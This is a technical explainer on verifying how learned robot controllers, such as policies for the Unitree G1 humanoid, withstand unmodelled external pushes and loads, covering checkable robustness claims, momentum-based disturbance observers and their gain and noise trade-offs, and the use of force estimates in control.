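# Verifying how learned robot controllers respond to unmodelled external forces

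## What happens when a learned controller is pushed, and what can be claimed about it

A learned robot controller, or *policy*, is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Developers usually train it by trial and error in a physics simulator, whereas older methods derived the commands from equations. Policies now run many walking robots and some flying robots and manipulators, and they often recover from rough treatment. Predicting how a policy will respond when something pushes, pulls or loads the robot in a way that training did not cover is much harder. Its behaviour depends on hundreds of thousands of numerical weights, and a robot that has recovered from a hundred shoves may still fall at the next one.

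Verification here means establishing which external forces a controller withstands, and under what conditions, in a form that other people can check. An external force is any push, pull, load or contact that acts on the robot from outside. Force and torque together make a *wrench*. A force is *unmodelled* if neither the robot's model nor the controller's training represented its size, direction, timing or location.

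### One push through the control stack

The Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research laboratories, is a good running example. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) used a typical set-up to train a family of policies for its 29 driven joints. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the angular velocity of the robot's pelvis, the direction of gravity relative to the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, the previous action, and a description of the motion to follow. It also receives the last ten steps of the same data. None of these inputs is a force. The policy outputs 29 numbers, which the software converts into target angles for the joints.

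A proportional-derivative (PD) loop then turns each target into a motor torque:

torque = kp × (target angle − measured angle) − kd × joint speed

The gain kp acts like the stiffness of a spring and kd like a damper, and the software clips the resulting torque at the motor's limit. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's nominal settings, the knee has a kp of about 99 newton-metres per radian and the elbow about 14. If the targets don't change, a steady extra load of one newton-metre therefore bends the knee by 0.6° and the elbow by 4°.

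When someone shoves the robot at the pelvis, its body starts to accelerate at once and its joints drift off their targets. For the first few hundredths of a second, the policy has not yet responded, and the PD loop makes the robot in effect a set of springs and dampers holding an old pose. Part of the delay comes from the policy's update rate. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) simulates the G1's body at 200 Hz and updates the policy at 50 Hz, so each set of targets lasts four physics steps. If a shove lands just after one reading, the policy doesn't get the next for almost 20 milliseconds. Computing the response also takes time. On a real G1, *iGPC* (2026), a controller that lets a humanoid steady itself on nearby objects, needed about 18 milliseconds per update. The motors add further lag.

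A statement about "the policy" is therefore a statement about the whole stack. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman measured a peak torque of 54.5 newton-metres in a crouching motion with their nominal version, and 75.2 with stiffer gains and a policy retrained to match. In some systems, the network also controls only part of the body. *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (Yeom, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that drives the twelve leg joints and three waist joints, while a conventional geometric calculation moves the arms.

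### Where the force enters the equation of motion

The standard equation for a robot of this kind is

M(q)v̇ + C(q,v)v + g(q) = τ + J(q)ᵀF

The configuration q consists of the position and orientation of the base and all the joint angles. The vector v contains the corresponding velocities, six for the base and one per joint, so 35 for the G1, and v̇ is their rate of change. The inertia matrix M(q) relates accelerations to the forces they require, including the load that one moving part puts on another. C(q,v)v contains the Coriolis and centrifugal terms, g(q) is gravity, τ is the motor torque, and F is the external wrench.

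J(q) is the Jacobian of the point where F acts. It converts v into the velocity of that point, and its transpose converts a force applied there into a load on each of the 35 coordinates. If the robot has several contacts, the equation has one J(q)ᵀF term for each, as in *SixthSense* (2026), a method for estimating wrenches on humanoids. The ground under the feet also counts as a contact.

Where a force acts matters because the Jacobian, which converts the force into joint torques, depends on the point of contact. A downward force of 40 newtons on the hand, a quarter of a metre out from the elbow's axis, puts a torque of 10 newton-metres on the elbow. In theory, that is enough to bend the elbow by about 40° if its target stays fixed. The same force on the pelvis loads no joint directly, but it still affects the joints. *CARO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, traces the effect of a push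 on the base to the joints through both the inertial coupling between base and legs and the change in the forces under the feet.

The first six entries of τ are always zero because no motor acts on the base. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, concludes from this that no change of posture can accelerate the robot's centre of mass sideways without a net horizontal force from outside. To stop a drift, the robot needs such a force, normally from friction under its feet, which cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the load on them. For a 35-kilogram robot on a level floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the lowest value Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used in training, the limit is about 100 newtons. A steady horizontal pull above that will drag the robot along whatever the network computes, unless the robot finds a handhold. A simple calculation can therefore refute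 some claims of robustness before anyone runs a test.

On hardware, F is rarely measured. Joint friction, wrong masses and motor errors also make the two sides of the equation differ, and Lyu and colleagues combine these effects with the external force in a single disturbance term. Algorithms called disturbance observers estimate that term from the robot's motion.

### Training on sampled pushes

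To train a controller in simulation, developers let thousands of copies of the robot act, score them, and adjust the network's weights to raise the expected score. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran 8,192 copies at once for roughly 25 hours on one graphics card. Since no simulator matches the real machine, developers randomly vary the simulated one, a practice known as *domain randomisation*. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) gives a typical list of variations: pushes, delays between command and action, PD gains, mass, friction and, for the G1, the centre of mass.

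Many of the "pushes" on such lists are not forces. The documentation of Isaac Lab, a simulation framework for robot learning, describes a function that sets the velocity of the robot's base to a random value, with an effect similar to a random impulse. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use velocity pushes of up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis, every one to three seconds. For a 35-kilogram robot, a push of 0.5 metres per second changes momentum by 17.5 newton-seconds, about the same as a force of 175 newtons applied for a tenth of a second. But the velocity change is instantaneous and applies only to the base. A policy trained only with such pushes has not been trained on sustained forces, such as a person leaning on the robot, or on forces applied elsewhere, such as a bag hanging from its wrist.

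Training can also use richer disturbances. Isaac Lab has a separate function for applying forces and torques to chosen bodies, and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the joints by up to 50 newton-metres and the base by up to 80 newtons. These methods widen the range of sampled forces, but training still optimises an average over the samples. That average excludes forces outside the range and gives very little weight to a rare sequence of forces within it, even if that sequence is fatal.

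In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how wide the second gap can be. They tested a simple policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, as it walked forward on flat simulated ground at 0.4 metres per second. They used four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum size in random directions, and a short impact of 0.2 seconds. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials. They then trained a second network to choose the pushes, under the same limit of 100 newtons on each horizontal axis, and the robot fell every time. Another policy, trained under random forces of up to 100 newtons, withstood larger pushes than a policy without that training, but it still fell.

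The thousand trials without a failure were good evidence about random pushes, but not about every possible sequence of pushes up to 100 newtons. Readers could easily take "robust to 100 N" to mean that the controller withstands all of them.

### New in size, in timing or in place

The most obvious way a force can differ from those used in training is in size. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid received a one-second push on its base, in a random direction, every five seconds, with 20 repeats per setting. At 30 newtons all four policies did equally well, but at 50 newtons the baseline failed completely while two of the others stayed up in half their trials. That ranking could not have been predicted from the results at 30 newtons. A robot's response does not scale smoothly with the force, because motors saturate,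 feet slip, and the step needed to restore balance eventually becomes too long for the leg to make in time. Forces beyond the training range don't always cause a fall, though. Lyu and colleagues trained with forces of up to 40 newtons and tested at 60. Their policy, which takes an estimate of the disturbance as an input, held its speed and heading better than an otherwise identical policy without the estimate.

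A force can also have an unfamiliar time profile even when its size is within the familiar range. A short shove leaves momentum that the robot can absorb with one good step. A steady pull requires the robot to lean against it for as long as it lasts. An alternating force can repeatedly arrive when the robot's weight is on the wrong foot. The experiment on ANYmal comes close to isolating the effect of the time profile, since the standard tests and the trained attacker pushed the same part of the body under the same limit and differed in how the forces changed over time. Yeom and colleagues train with both sustained loads and short impulses, which are two of very many kinds of time profile.

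The clearest evidence on forces applied where a policy has not been trained to expect them comes from Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, who hung weights on the right hand of a real G1. They compared two matched policies, one trained with only the usual base pushes and the other also trained with random forces on the hands. Under 4 kilograms, the elbow moved 15.5° from its unloaded position with the first policy and 6.6° with the second. Since the PD gains were the same, the difference must come from the targets the two networks produced. The second policy also held 6 kilograms, nearly 60 newtons, although hand forces in its training were capped at 20 newtons. In this case, training with forces at the hand seems to have mattered more than training with forces of that size, but the comparison rests on one run per policy. Tests without disturbances would not have revealed the difference, since both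 policies completed all 1,024 test motions in simulation without a fall.

The effect of a force's direction depends on where the force is applied. In *ThorArena* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids under load, carrying water mainly disturbed upper-body tracking, while sustained horizontal pushing threatened balance and was the hardest interaction tested.

### A claim that others can check

"Robust to pushes" rules nothing out, so no test can contradict it. A checkable claim has five parts.

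A claim about how a controller responds to pushes needs a *disturbance set*, the stated collection of forces for which the claim is meant to hold. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the magnitude of each push from a range, its direction from the full circle, and its target from the head, torso and pelvis. The torso test of Lyu and colleagues is narrower and easier to repeat. It applies a constant horizontal force of 20, 40 or 60 newtons, forwards or backwards, for ten seconds, with no moment.

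A claim about how a controller responds to a push needs to specify the robot's *starting states*, because a shove that a standing robot withstands may topple one with a foot in the air. Lyu and colleagues let the robot settle for a second, then apply the force while it tracks a commanded walking speed of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.1 metres per second.

A claim about how a controller responds to a push needs to define failure. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman define a fall as contact between the torso and the ground, while Shi and colleagues also count collisions at the base. The definition can change how controllers rank. In *ThorArena*, the SONIC controller had the second-highest survival rate under external forces but the largest errors in body position, so how well it did depends on whether the task was to stay upright or to keep the hands in position.

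The *strength of the guarantee* has three grades. A proof covers every force in the set. A probabilistic guarantee covers forces drawn from a stated distribution, at a stated confidence level. A failed search means that an algorithm spent a given effort looking for a force that would make the robot fall and found none.

The last element is the *assumptions* about masses, friction, motor limits, delays, sensor noise and, for simulated work, the simulator's fidelity. Shi and colleagues could control forces only in simulation and left forces out of their attacks on the real robot, so their results on pushes depend on the simulated physics.

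For example, *iGPC* tests a comparison policy that balances with the legs alone. In each trial, the policy controls a simulated G1 that stands within reach of a rail and receives two pushes.

| Part of the claim | "Robust to pushes", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Disturbance set | Two pushes per trial, with a push-induced change of velocity between 1.5 and 2.0 m/s |
| Starting states | Standing beside a rail, in the initial states that the simulator generates |
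| Failure | Knee, pelvis, torso or head presses on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row (60 ms) |
| Strength | Probability: 12 falls in 512 trials (2.3%), hence a fall rate below about 3.8% with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | Trials are independent draws; the simulator's contacts, motors and sensors match the robot; 50 Hz policy with unchanged PD gains |

The 3.8% is a standard upper confidence limit for 12 falls in 512 independent trials, and it applies only to pushes drawn in the same way. It depends heavily on the range of push speeds in the first row. When that range was raised by half a metre per second, to between 2.0 and 2.5, the same policy fell 94 times in 512 trials, almost eight times as often. Between 2.5 and 3.0 metres per second it fell 207 times, or 40%. The row on starting states is the weakest as it stands, because anyone repeating the count would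 need figures for the spread of postures and rail positions. On hardware, *iGPC* reports that the robot grasped the rail after a push but gives no fall rate, so the 3.8% applies only to the simulator.

Different kinds of evidence support different parts of a claim. A mathematical proof supports the strongest claim but usually requires more assumptions. A search for the worst force tests the claim across the disturbance set. If it finds one fall, a claim of certainty is false, and either the set has to shrink or the policy has to improve. Push tests on a real robot support a probabilistic claim that doesn't depend on a simulator, but only for pushes that a test rig can repeat. Observers and force sensors help establish which force acted on the robot. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a fall in the field lay inside the disturbance set. A safety filter, a runtime component that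 overrides risky actions, changes the controller, so the claim has to cover the policy and the filter together.

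## Estimating an external force from the robot's own motion

A disturbance observer estimates external forces on a robot from joint angles, velocities and motor torques, which the robot already records. It compares the robot's motion with the motion that its motors and gravity should have produced.

If d stands for the lumped disturbance, the equation of motion becomes

M(q)v̇ + C(q,v)v + g(q) = τ + d

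Here d covers model errors and the load JᵀF of every external force the model omits. Subtraction would give d if the acceleration v̇ were known, but robots rarely measure it, and differentiating velocity amplifies noise. For example, if noise makes two successive velocity readings of a 35-kilogram body, taken 20 milliseconds apart, differ by 0.05 metres per second, the apparent acceleration is 2.5 metres per second squared. The subtraction then gives a false force of almost 90 newtons.

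### The momentum observer

De Luca and Mattone (2003), in *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta*, presented a method that does not need the acceleration. They designed it to detect failing motors, but it also works for external pushes, because a motor that delivers too little torque and a hand that pushes against the joint appear in the same place in the equation.

The derivation starts from the generalised momentum, p = M(q)v, which for a single body is just mass times velocity. Its rate of change is

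ṗ = Ṁv + Mv̇

The equation of motion gives Mv̇ = τ + d − Cv − g. Substituting this removes the acceleration:

ṗ = τ + d + (Ṁ − C)v − g

With the standard choice of C, the inertia matrix satisfies Ṁ = C + Cᵀ. The bracket therefore reduces to Cᵀ, and

ṗ = τ + d + Cᵀv − g

The observer's output, the residual r, should move towards d at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

ṙ = K(d − r)

The gain K is a positive number per second, or a diagonal matrix with one such number for each coordinate. This rule can't run on a robot as it stands, because d is unknown and replacing it with ṗ − τ − Cᵀv + g requires the derivative of the momentum. An auxiliary variable, z = r − Kp, solves the problem. Its rate of change is ṙ − Kṗ, in which the two Kṗ terms cancel:

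ż = −K(τ + Cᵀv − g + r), with r = z + Kp

Every term on the right is now available. At each time step, the computer calculates p, Cᵀv and g from the model, adds Kp to z to get the residual r, and then updates z. Any change in momentum that the motors, gravity and the robot's own motion don't account for appears in r.

Lyu and colleagues run an observer of this form on the G1 at 50 Hz. Their simulator, MuJoCo, supplies Cv + g as a single quantity, so they simplify the observer by using −Cv in place of the derivation's Cᵀv. The residual then settles towards d + Ṁv instead of d. To measure the effect, they ran a second observer with the exact term while the robot walked with known torques injected at four joints. The two residuals were almost identical.

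Since K is diagonal, a disturbance on one coordinate affects only the matching entry of r. An observer built on velocity instead of momentum lacks this property, because the inverse of the inertia matrix enters its error equation and couples the joints. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, simulated a torque of 10 newton-metres on the third joint of a seven-joint arm in two poses, and only the velocity observer's response changed with the pose.

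Monitoring momentum can also detect forces that monitoring energy misses. When Haddadin and colleagues monitored a real arm's energy, a strong vertical force produced no signal while the arm stood still or moved horizontally, because the force did no work in either case. The momentum residual responds even when the arm is at rest, because holding the arm still against an external force takes different motor torques than holding it against gravity alone.

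Chen, Ballance and colleagues (2000), in *A Nonlinear Disturbance Observer for Robotic Manipulators*, had already used an auxiliary variable to eliminate the acceleration. Their observer corrects its estimate using the mismatch between the measured motion and the model. They chose a function of position and velocity whose derivative cancels the acceleration term. For a two-link arm with a constant disturbance, they proved that the estimation error shrinks to zero from any starting point, provided a design parameter satisfies a condition involving the second link's top speed. The momentum observer has no such condition, because its error equation contains neither speed nor inertia.

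The two designs are the same when the inertia matrix is constant. *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the model of a four-legged robot by using a fixed diagonal inertia matrix, and treats the resulting errors as part of the disturbance.

### How far the estimate lags

If a disturbance jumps from zero to F and stays there, the solution of ṙ = K(d − r) is

r = F(1 − e^(−Kt))

The residual reaches 63% of F after 1/K seconds and 95% after 3/K seconds. Lyu and colleagues use K = 3 per second on hardware, so the residual takes a third of a second to reach 63% and one second to reach 95%.

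Many pushes are over by then. If a net horizontal force of 60 newtons acts on the body for a tenth of a second, the residual at K = 3 climbs to 60 × (1 − e^(−0.3)), or about 16 newtons, and then decays. It reaches 6 newtons at K = 1, the value that Han and colleagues use, and 57 newtons at K = 30.

A low peak in the residual is also ambiguous. At K = 3, a blow of 600 newtons lasting a hundredth of a second raises the residual to about 18 newtons, hardly more than the much gentler shove does. Both deliver an impulse of 6 newton-seconds, which equals the area under the residual once it has decayed. A slow observer can therefore help to check a disturbance set stated in newton-seconds, but not one stated in peak newtons. Model error can still distort the area, since a constant error of 5 newtons adds 10 newton-seconds in two seconds.

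For disturbances that change gradually, the lag has a strict limit. Let δ = d − r be the error. Its rate of change is ḋ − Kδ, which integrates to

δ(t) = δ(0)e^(−Kt) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−K(t−s)) ḋ(s) ds

If the disturbance never changes faster than D, replacing ḋ by D in the integral gives

|δ(t)| ≤ |δ(0)|e^(−Kt) + (D/K)(1 − e^(−Kt))

The first term decays to zero, and the error settles within D/K. Han and colleagues prove this bound for their observer. No smaller bound holds in general, because a steadily rising force reaches this one. If someone leans on the robot with a force that grows by 100 newtons per second, the residual at K = 3 eventually lags the force by about 33 newtons. For a constant payload, D is zero, so the final error is also zero if the rest of the model is right.

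For a step force, D is infinite, so the bound is too. Real forces take some time to build up, which makes D finite, but the bound can still be too loose to be useful. A shove that rises to 60 newtons in ten milliseconds has D = 6,000 newtons per second, so at K = 3 per second the bound is 2,000 newtons, even though a residual that starts at zero can't be wrong by more than 60 newtons in this case. Bringing the bound down to 6 newtons would take a gain of 1,000 per second, but with the simplest update rule at 50 Hz, any gain above 100 per second makes the residual oscillate with growing amplitude.

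Han and colleagues assume that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate because payloads, friction and wear change slowly. They calculate the forces at the feet, which jump at every step, separately from the disturbance. The assumption is reasonable for payloads, but their list of disturbances also includes external forces. A sudden push is as abrupt as a footfall, so the bound can't support a claim about sudden pushes.

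An observer may still perform better than its theory guarantees. Chen and colleagues designed theirs assuming a constant disturbance, then tested it in simulation on joint friction, which changes abruptly whenever a joint reverses. The estimate followed the friction closely. This is evidence about that arm and that friction, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer would track other disturbances as well.

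### Speed against noise

A higher gain would cure most of the lag if velocity readings were perfect. The residual contains the term Kp = KMv, so an error in v goes straight into r, multiplied by the gain and the inertia. Garofalo, Mansfeld and colleagues, in *Sliding Mode Momentum Observers for Estimation of External Torques and Joint Acceleration*, derive the relation for fast noise that averages to zero:

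noise in the estimate = K × M × noise in the velocity

For a 35-kilogram body with velocity noise of 0.05 metres per second, this comes to about 5 newtons at K = 3 and 52 newtons at K = 30.

| Gain K (per second) | Time to reach 63% of a step | Peak estimate for 60 N lasting 0.1 s | Final lag behind a force rising at 100 N/s | Noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 6 N | 100 N | 2 N |
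| 3 | 0.33 s | 16 N | 33 N | 5 N |
| 30 | 0.03 s | 57 N | 3 N | 52 N |

At K = 30 the estimate of the short push is nearly the right size, but the noise is almost as large. Lowering the gain helps, but no gain can lift the peak above about 3.4 times the noise, because the push delivers 6 newton-seconds and the velocity noise amounts to 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 newton-seconds of apparent momentum. A higher ratio requires a better velocity measurement or further filtering.

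A constant offset in the measured velocity fades from the residual, but an offset that drifts by 0.1 metres per second every second has the same effect on the residual as a force of 3.5 newtons on the same body. This matters for walking robots because no joint sensor measures the velocity of the base. Lyu and colleagues obtain it from a laser scanner. *CARO* avoids the problem by modelling the legs as if the base were fixed, which needs only joint positions, joint velocities and commanded torques. However, any effect of the moving base on the legs then has to be corrected for separately, or it ends up in the residual.

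Industrial arms have a fixed base and can use much higher gains. In their simulation of an arm striking a human head, Haddadin and colleagues found that the residual rose almost immediately only if the gain was at least 500 per second. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second.

In *An Identification Scheme for Robot Actuator Faults*, De Luca and Mattone (2005) tested a small two-link robot whose joint velocities came from differentiated positions. A gain of 50 was too high for the sensors. The residual reacted quickly but crossed the alarm threshold several times during normal operation, and a 10% loss of motor power was hard to distinguish from the noise.

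A threshold is necessary because the residual is never exactly zero. Haddadin and colleagues recommend recording the largest residual during motion without contact and adding a margin. In one experiment they set the threshold at 5% of each joint's maximum torque, which was 9 newton-metres at the first two joints. A push half a metre from either axis must exceed 18 newtons to register at that joint.

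Another remedy is to smooth the residual after computing it, but this adds more delay. Lyu and colleagues use a second-order Butterworth low-pass filter with a cutoff at 1 Hz. For slow changes, the filter adds about 0.23 seconds to the observer's 0.33-second delay, so the estimate of a force rising at 100 newtons per second lags by about 56 newtons instead of 33. For the short push, the estimate's peak falls from 16 newtons to about 9 and arrives about 0.45 seconds after the push began, by which time the policy has issued more than twenty new sets of joint targets. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their observer responds late to impulsive pushes.

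The robot's mechanics also limit how quickly it can detect an external force, whatever the gain or filter. Haddadin and colleagues drove an arm into a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about ten milliseconds, but the estimated torque began to rise noticeably only after five, because the flexible joints and links delayed the signal reaching the sensors.

If the only sensors are on the motor, the gearbox matters as well. Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026), in *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics*, derive the highest frequency at which a load on the joint still shows up clearly in the motor's acceleration. With joint stiffness k, load inertia J_L, motor inertia J_M and gear ratio i, its square is approximately

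ω² = (1 + √2) k (1/J_L + 1/(i²J_M))

A higher gear ratio shrinks the last term and so lowers the limit. In their illustration, with a stiffness of 10,000 newton-metres per radian and a load inertia of 1 kilogram metre squared, the limit approaches 25 Hz at high ratios, which is too low to follow a ten-millisecond impact.

### Adding the disturbance as a second state

The observer described so far has one internal variable per coordinate. Its response to noise can be improved by estimating the momentum as well, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation*, do. Their second-order momentum observer predicts the momentum p̂ from the model and uses the prediction error to correct both estimates:

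rate of change of p̂ = τ + Cᵀv − g + r + K₁(p − p̂)

ṙ = K₂(p − p̂)

They set K₁ = 2ζω and K₂ = ω², where ω determines the speed and ζ the damping. With ζ = 1 and ω = 6 per second, the residual trails a steadily rising force by a third of a second, as with the first-order observer at K = 3. Because r now comes from integrating the prediction error, very fast velocity noise largely averages out instead of passing through at full strength, but the response starts more slowly. The estimate of the 60-newton push peaks at about 13 newtons, a tenth of a second after the push has ended.

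The momentum version is a special case of the extended state observer, which treats the unknown disturbance as an additional state and estimates it along with the others. For a robot joint, the usual extended state observer has position, velocity and disturbance as its states and measures only position. It therefore estimates velocity, which the momentum version needs as an input. However, it expresses the disturbance as an acceleration. Converting between torque and acceleration requires the inverse of the inertia matrix, so a push on one link appears as a disturbance at several joints unless the observer models the coupling between them. The momentum version works in units of force and torque and keeps the joints separate.

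De Luca and Mattone's 2005 paper applies the same idea to the output of a momentum observer. They lowered its gain from 50 to 0.01, which made the residual less noisy but very slow to respond, and added a second observer that treated the fault as an extra state. The combination detected the faults, including the 10% power loss, promptly and without false alarms. Its error bound again assumes that the fault changes at a limited rate.

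Sliding-mode observers correct their estimates with terms that switch sign with the error. In theory, the version by Garofalo and colleagues reaches the exact disturbance in finite time, even while the disturbance is changing. This result also requires a known limit on how fast the disturbance changes, and the estimate falls behind when the disturbance changes faster than that. A true step violates the assumptions behind all of these guarantees. In simulations by Garofalo and colleagues, the noise in the estimate was almost independent of the link's mass, although noisier velocities increased the lag. Borremans and colleagues report that a sliding-mode observer outperformed a classical one by 35% in detecting fast impacts on a single-joint test rig.

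### From joint loads to a force at a point

The residual lists the loads on the robot's coordinates, while a disturbance set usually specifies forces at points on its body. A single entry in the residual is not enough to determine a force and where it acts. For example, a load of 10 newton-metres at the elbow could come from 40 newtons acting 0.25 metres from the elbow's axis, or from 100 newtons acting 0.1 metres from it.

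If the point of contact is known, so is its Jacobian J, and the force has to satisfy JᵀF = r. The usual solution is

F̂ = (Jᵀ)⁺ r

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the best fit in the least-squares sense. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) describes this calculation for a robot arm that a person guides by its tool. In an experiment by Haddadin and colleagues, an arm carried a 2.4-kilogram mass of which its controller had no information. The calculation recovered the 23.5-newton weight while the arm was moving.

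When the contact point is unknown, an arm with a fixed base can sometimes locate it from the same data:

1. A force on the fourth link loads only the joints between that link and the base. The last joint with a residual above its threshold therefore indicates which link was touched. When a person blocked a moving arm at link 4, the residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds and those further out did not.
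2. The pseudoinverse for that link's own reference frame gives the equivalent force and moment there.
3. If the contact transmits a force but no moment of its own, the ratio of moment to force fixes the line along which the force acts.
4. This line typically crosses the surface of the link at two points, one for a push and one for a pull.

Haddadin and colleagues tested the method by placing a 1-kilogram mass at six positions on a stationary arm. The estimated contact points were between 0.4 and 1.2 centimetres off.

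The calculation has a unique answer only if every possible force at the contact produces a different set of joint loads. Recovering all six components of force and moment requires at least six joints between the base and the contact, so a touch on an arm's second link can't be fully reconstructed, even if its location is known. Some poses also prevent full reconstruction. For example, a force directed along a fully stretched arm puts no torque on the elbow or shoulder, because the structure carries it. When several forces fit the data, the pseudoinverse returns the smallest, which is zero for the stretched arm. For a single contact with a pure force and an otherwise perfect residual, the estimate is therefore a lower limit on the size of the true force. If the estimate exceeds the largest force in the disturbance set, the true force was outside the set, but a smaller estimate doesn't show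 that it was inside.

Simultaneous contacts create a similar ambiguity, and a legged robot nearly always has several. The G1's equation of motion has 35 rows. Wrenches on both feet, both hands, the pelvis and the torso have 36 components in total, so even a perfect residual couldn't determine them all.

Suppose someone pulls a standing G1 backwards at the pelvis with a steady 60 newtons and the robot holds still. Friction at the feet must then supply 60 newtons forwards. The two forces cancel in the residual's base entries, so the horizontal components there are zero, as they would be without the pull. The pull affects the leg entries instead, because the leg joints carry the load from the feet. If the feet and pelvis are the only points of contact, the twelve leg entries determine the two foot wrenches, except in singular poses such as a straight knee. Subtracting these wrenches from the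 base entries gives the pull. If the person might also be holding the torso or a hand, the calculation has to include those contacts too.

Zeng and colleagues face this problem on a robot with wheeled legs and an arm. A plain pseudoinverse can assign part of the ground force to the hand, so they search for the combination of forces that best fits the residual within physical limits. The ground can push on a wheel but not pull it, and sideways friction can't exceed what the load on the wheel allows. Among combinations that fit about equally well, the method favours small forces. Zeng and colleagues state that the resulting split is physically consistent but not necessarily unique, and they train a neural network to correct the remaining error.

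## Using the force estimate while the robot runs

While the robot is moving, developers have fed an estimate of the disturbance to the policy as an extra input, subtracted it from the motor torques, and built it into a safety condition that every action has to satisfy. Each use has improved measured performance. Some also come with a proof, but the proofs guarantee less than the experiments might suggest.

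### The estimate as an input to the policy

Lyu and colleagues built ADAPT so that the policy doesn't have to infer a push from the robot's motion alone. The G1's policy receives all 35 entries of the momentum observer's residual and the four previous sets. The software first divides the base forces by the robot's weight and each joint torque by the limit of that joint's motor, so an input of 0.5 at the elbow means a disturbance torque equal to half the elbow motor's limit.

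Lyu and colleagues calculate the motor torques from an ideal motor model instead of measuring them, so a weak motor also affects the residual. The observer has no separate term for forces from the ground. The software removes the constant offset that the load on the feet adds to the base's vertical entry, but the impact of each footfall remains. The network has to learn to distinguish patterns caused by walking from those caused by a push.

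To test the observer alone, Lyu and colleagues disconnected it from the policy. While the robot walked at 0.8 metres per second, they injected known torques at both shoulders, the left elbow and the waist. In simulation, the estimates followed the torques closely, and a torque at one joint hardly disturbed the estimates at the others. On the real robot, the estimates still showed when each torque began and the torques' relative sizes, but the errors were larger. Lyu and colleagues attribute the larger errors to effects such as joint friction and motor modelling errors. They injected no torques at the legs or the base, where ground forces mix with external ones.

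The policy first learned to walk without external forces, then trained under growing forces on the torso and hands. In the simulated torso test, it also outperformed the baseline, an otherwise identical policy without the force estimate, when forces of 40 and 60 newtons came from eight horizontal directions.

On the real G1, Lyu and colleagues hung weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms from the right hand and ran each policy three times at each combination of weight and walking speed. The baseline leaned towards the loaded side and drifted further sideways as the weight increased. The policy with the force estimate tilted its torso away from the load and walked straighter. Lyu and colleagues class the 4-kilogram load as outside the training distribution, although training had already applied forces to the hands. In another test, an operator pulled the standing robot by the torso and shoulder, and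 the policy with the estimate resisted more strongly than the baseline. That result is harder to reproduce because a person applied the force.

These comparisons don't show why the estimate helps. Both policies receive a history of five steps, about a tenth of a second. The observer and its filter respond over about half a second, so their output also gives the policy information from before those five steps. A baseline with a longer history would show how much of the benefit comes from the physics rather than from the longer history.

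Lyu and colleagues also used the residual to train a gentler gait, by penalising large disturbances at the leg joints. The penalised policy had smaller peaks in the leg residuals, both in simulation and over seven trials on the robot. But the G1 has no sensor for the true foot forces, so on hardware they judged the gait by the same residual that training had reduced. Images of the robot tiptoeing support the result but don't measure the force of impact.

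Besides the slow response to sudden pushes, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that combining fast impacts and slow loads in one signal can make the policy somewhat conservative. ADAPT has no guarantee, and even a perfect estimate would not provide one, because nothing limits how the network's output changes when the estimate leaves its training range.

### Subtracting the estimate from the motor torque

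The estimate can also act on the motors directly, without passing through the network. In PACE, Han and colleagues change the PD loop of a Lite3, a four-legged robot of 11.6 kilograms, to

torque = kp × (target angle − measured angle) − kd × joint speed − d̂

where d̂ is the estimated disturbance at the joint. Substituting this torque into the equation of motion leaves d − d̂ in place of d, so a good estimate removes most of the disturbance before the policy has to respond. The policy also receives d̂ as an input, as in ADAPT.

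Unlike ADAPT, PACE keeps the ground forces out of the disturbance. That requires a value for the force at each foot, which the Lite3 can't measure reliably. The software reconstructs it in four steps:

1. It differentiates the joint speeds and the body's rotation rate to obtain accelerations, and smooths them.
2. A rigid-body model calculates the torques that would produce the leg's motion if the foot touched nothing.
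3. The difference between these torques and the measured ones is the load that the ground puts on the leg's three joints. The software converts this load into a force at the foot, using a damped inverse of the Jacobian's transpose so that small errors don't grow too large in poses such as a straight knee.
4. It rejects forces that pull the foot down and limits the rest to 300 newtons vertically and to a friction coefficient of 1. It then smooths the result.

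In simulation, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the vertical force was 2.7 newtons, about 5% of the roughly 57 newtons each foot bears when two feet carry the robot. In one example, the estimate lagged by 3 milliseconds at touchdown and 9 milliseconds at lift-off. Replacing the simulator's foot forces with the estimates changed the observer's output by about 0.05 newton-metres per joint. Han and colleagues could not repeat this check on the robot because they did not have the true foot forces.

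The reconstruction can mistake other forces on a leg for ground forces, and an accuracy test in simulation may not reveal this. A leg has three joints and a foot force has three components, so every set of joint loads matches some foot force, except in singular poses. If a person holds a leg whose foot is on the ground, the software can attribute the person's force to the ground as long as the estimated ground force stays within the physical limits. The observer then treats the person's force as known, and it disappears from d̂.

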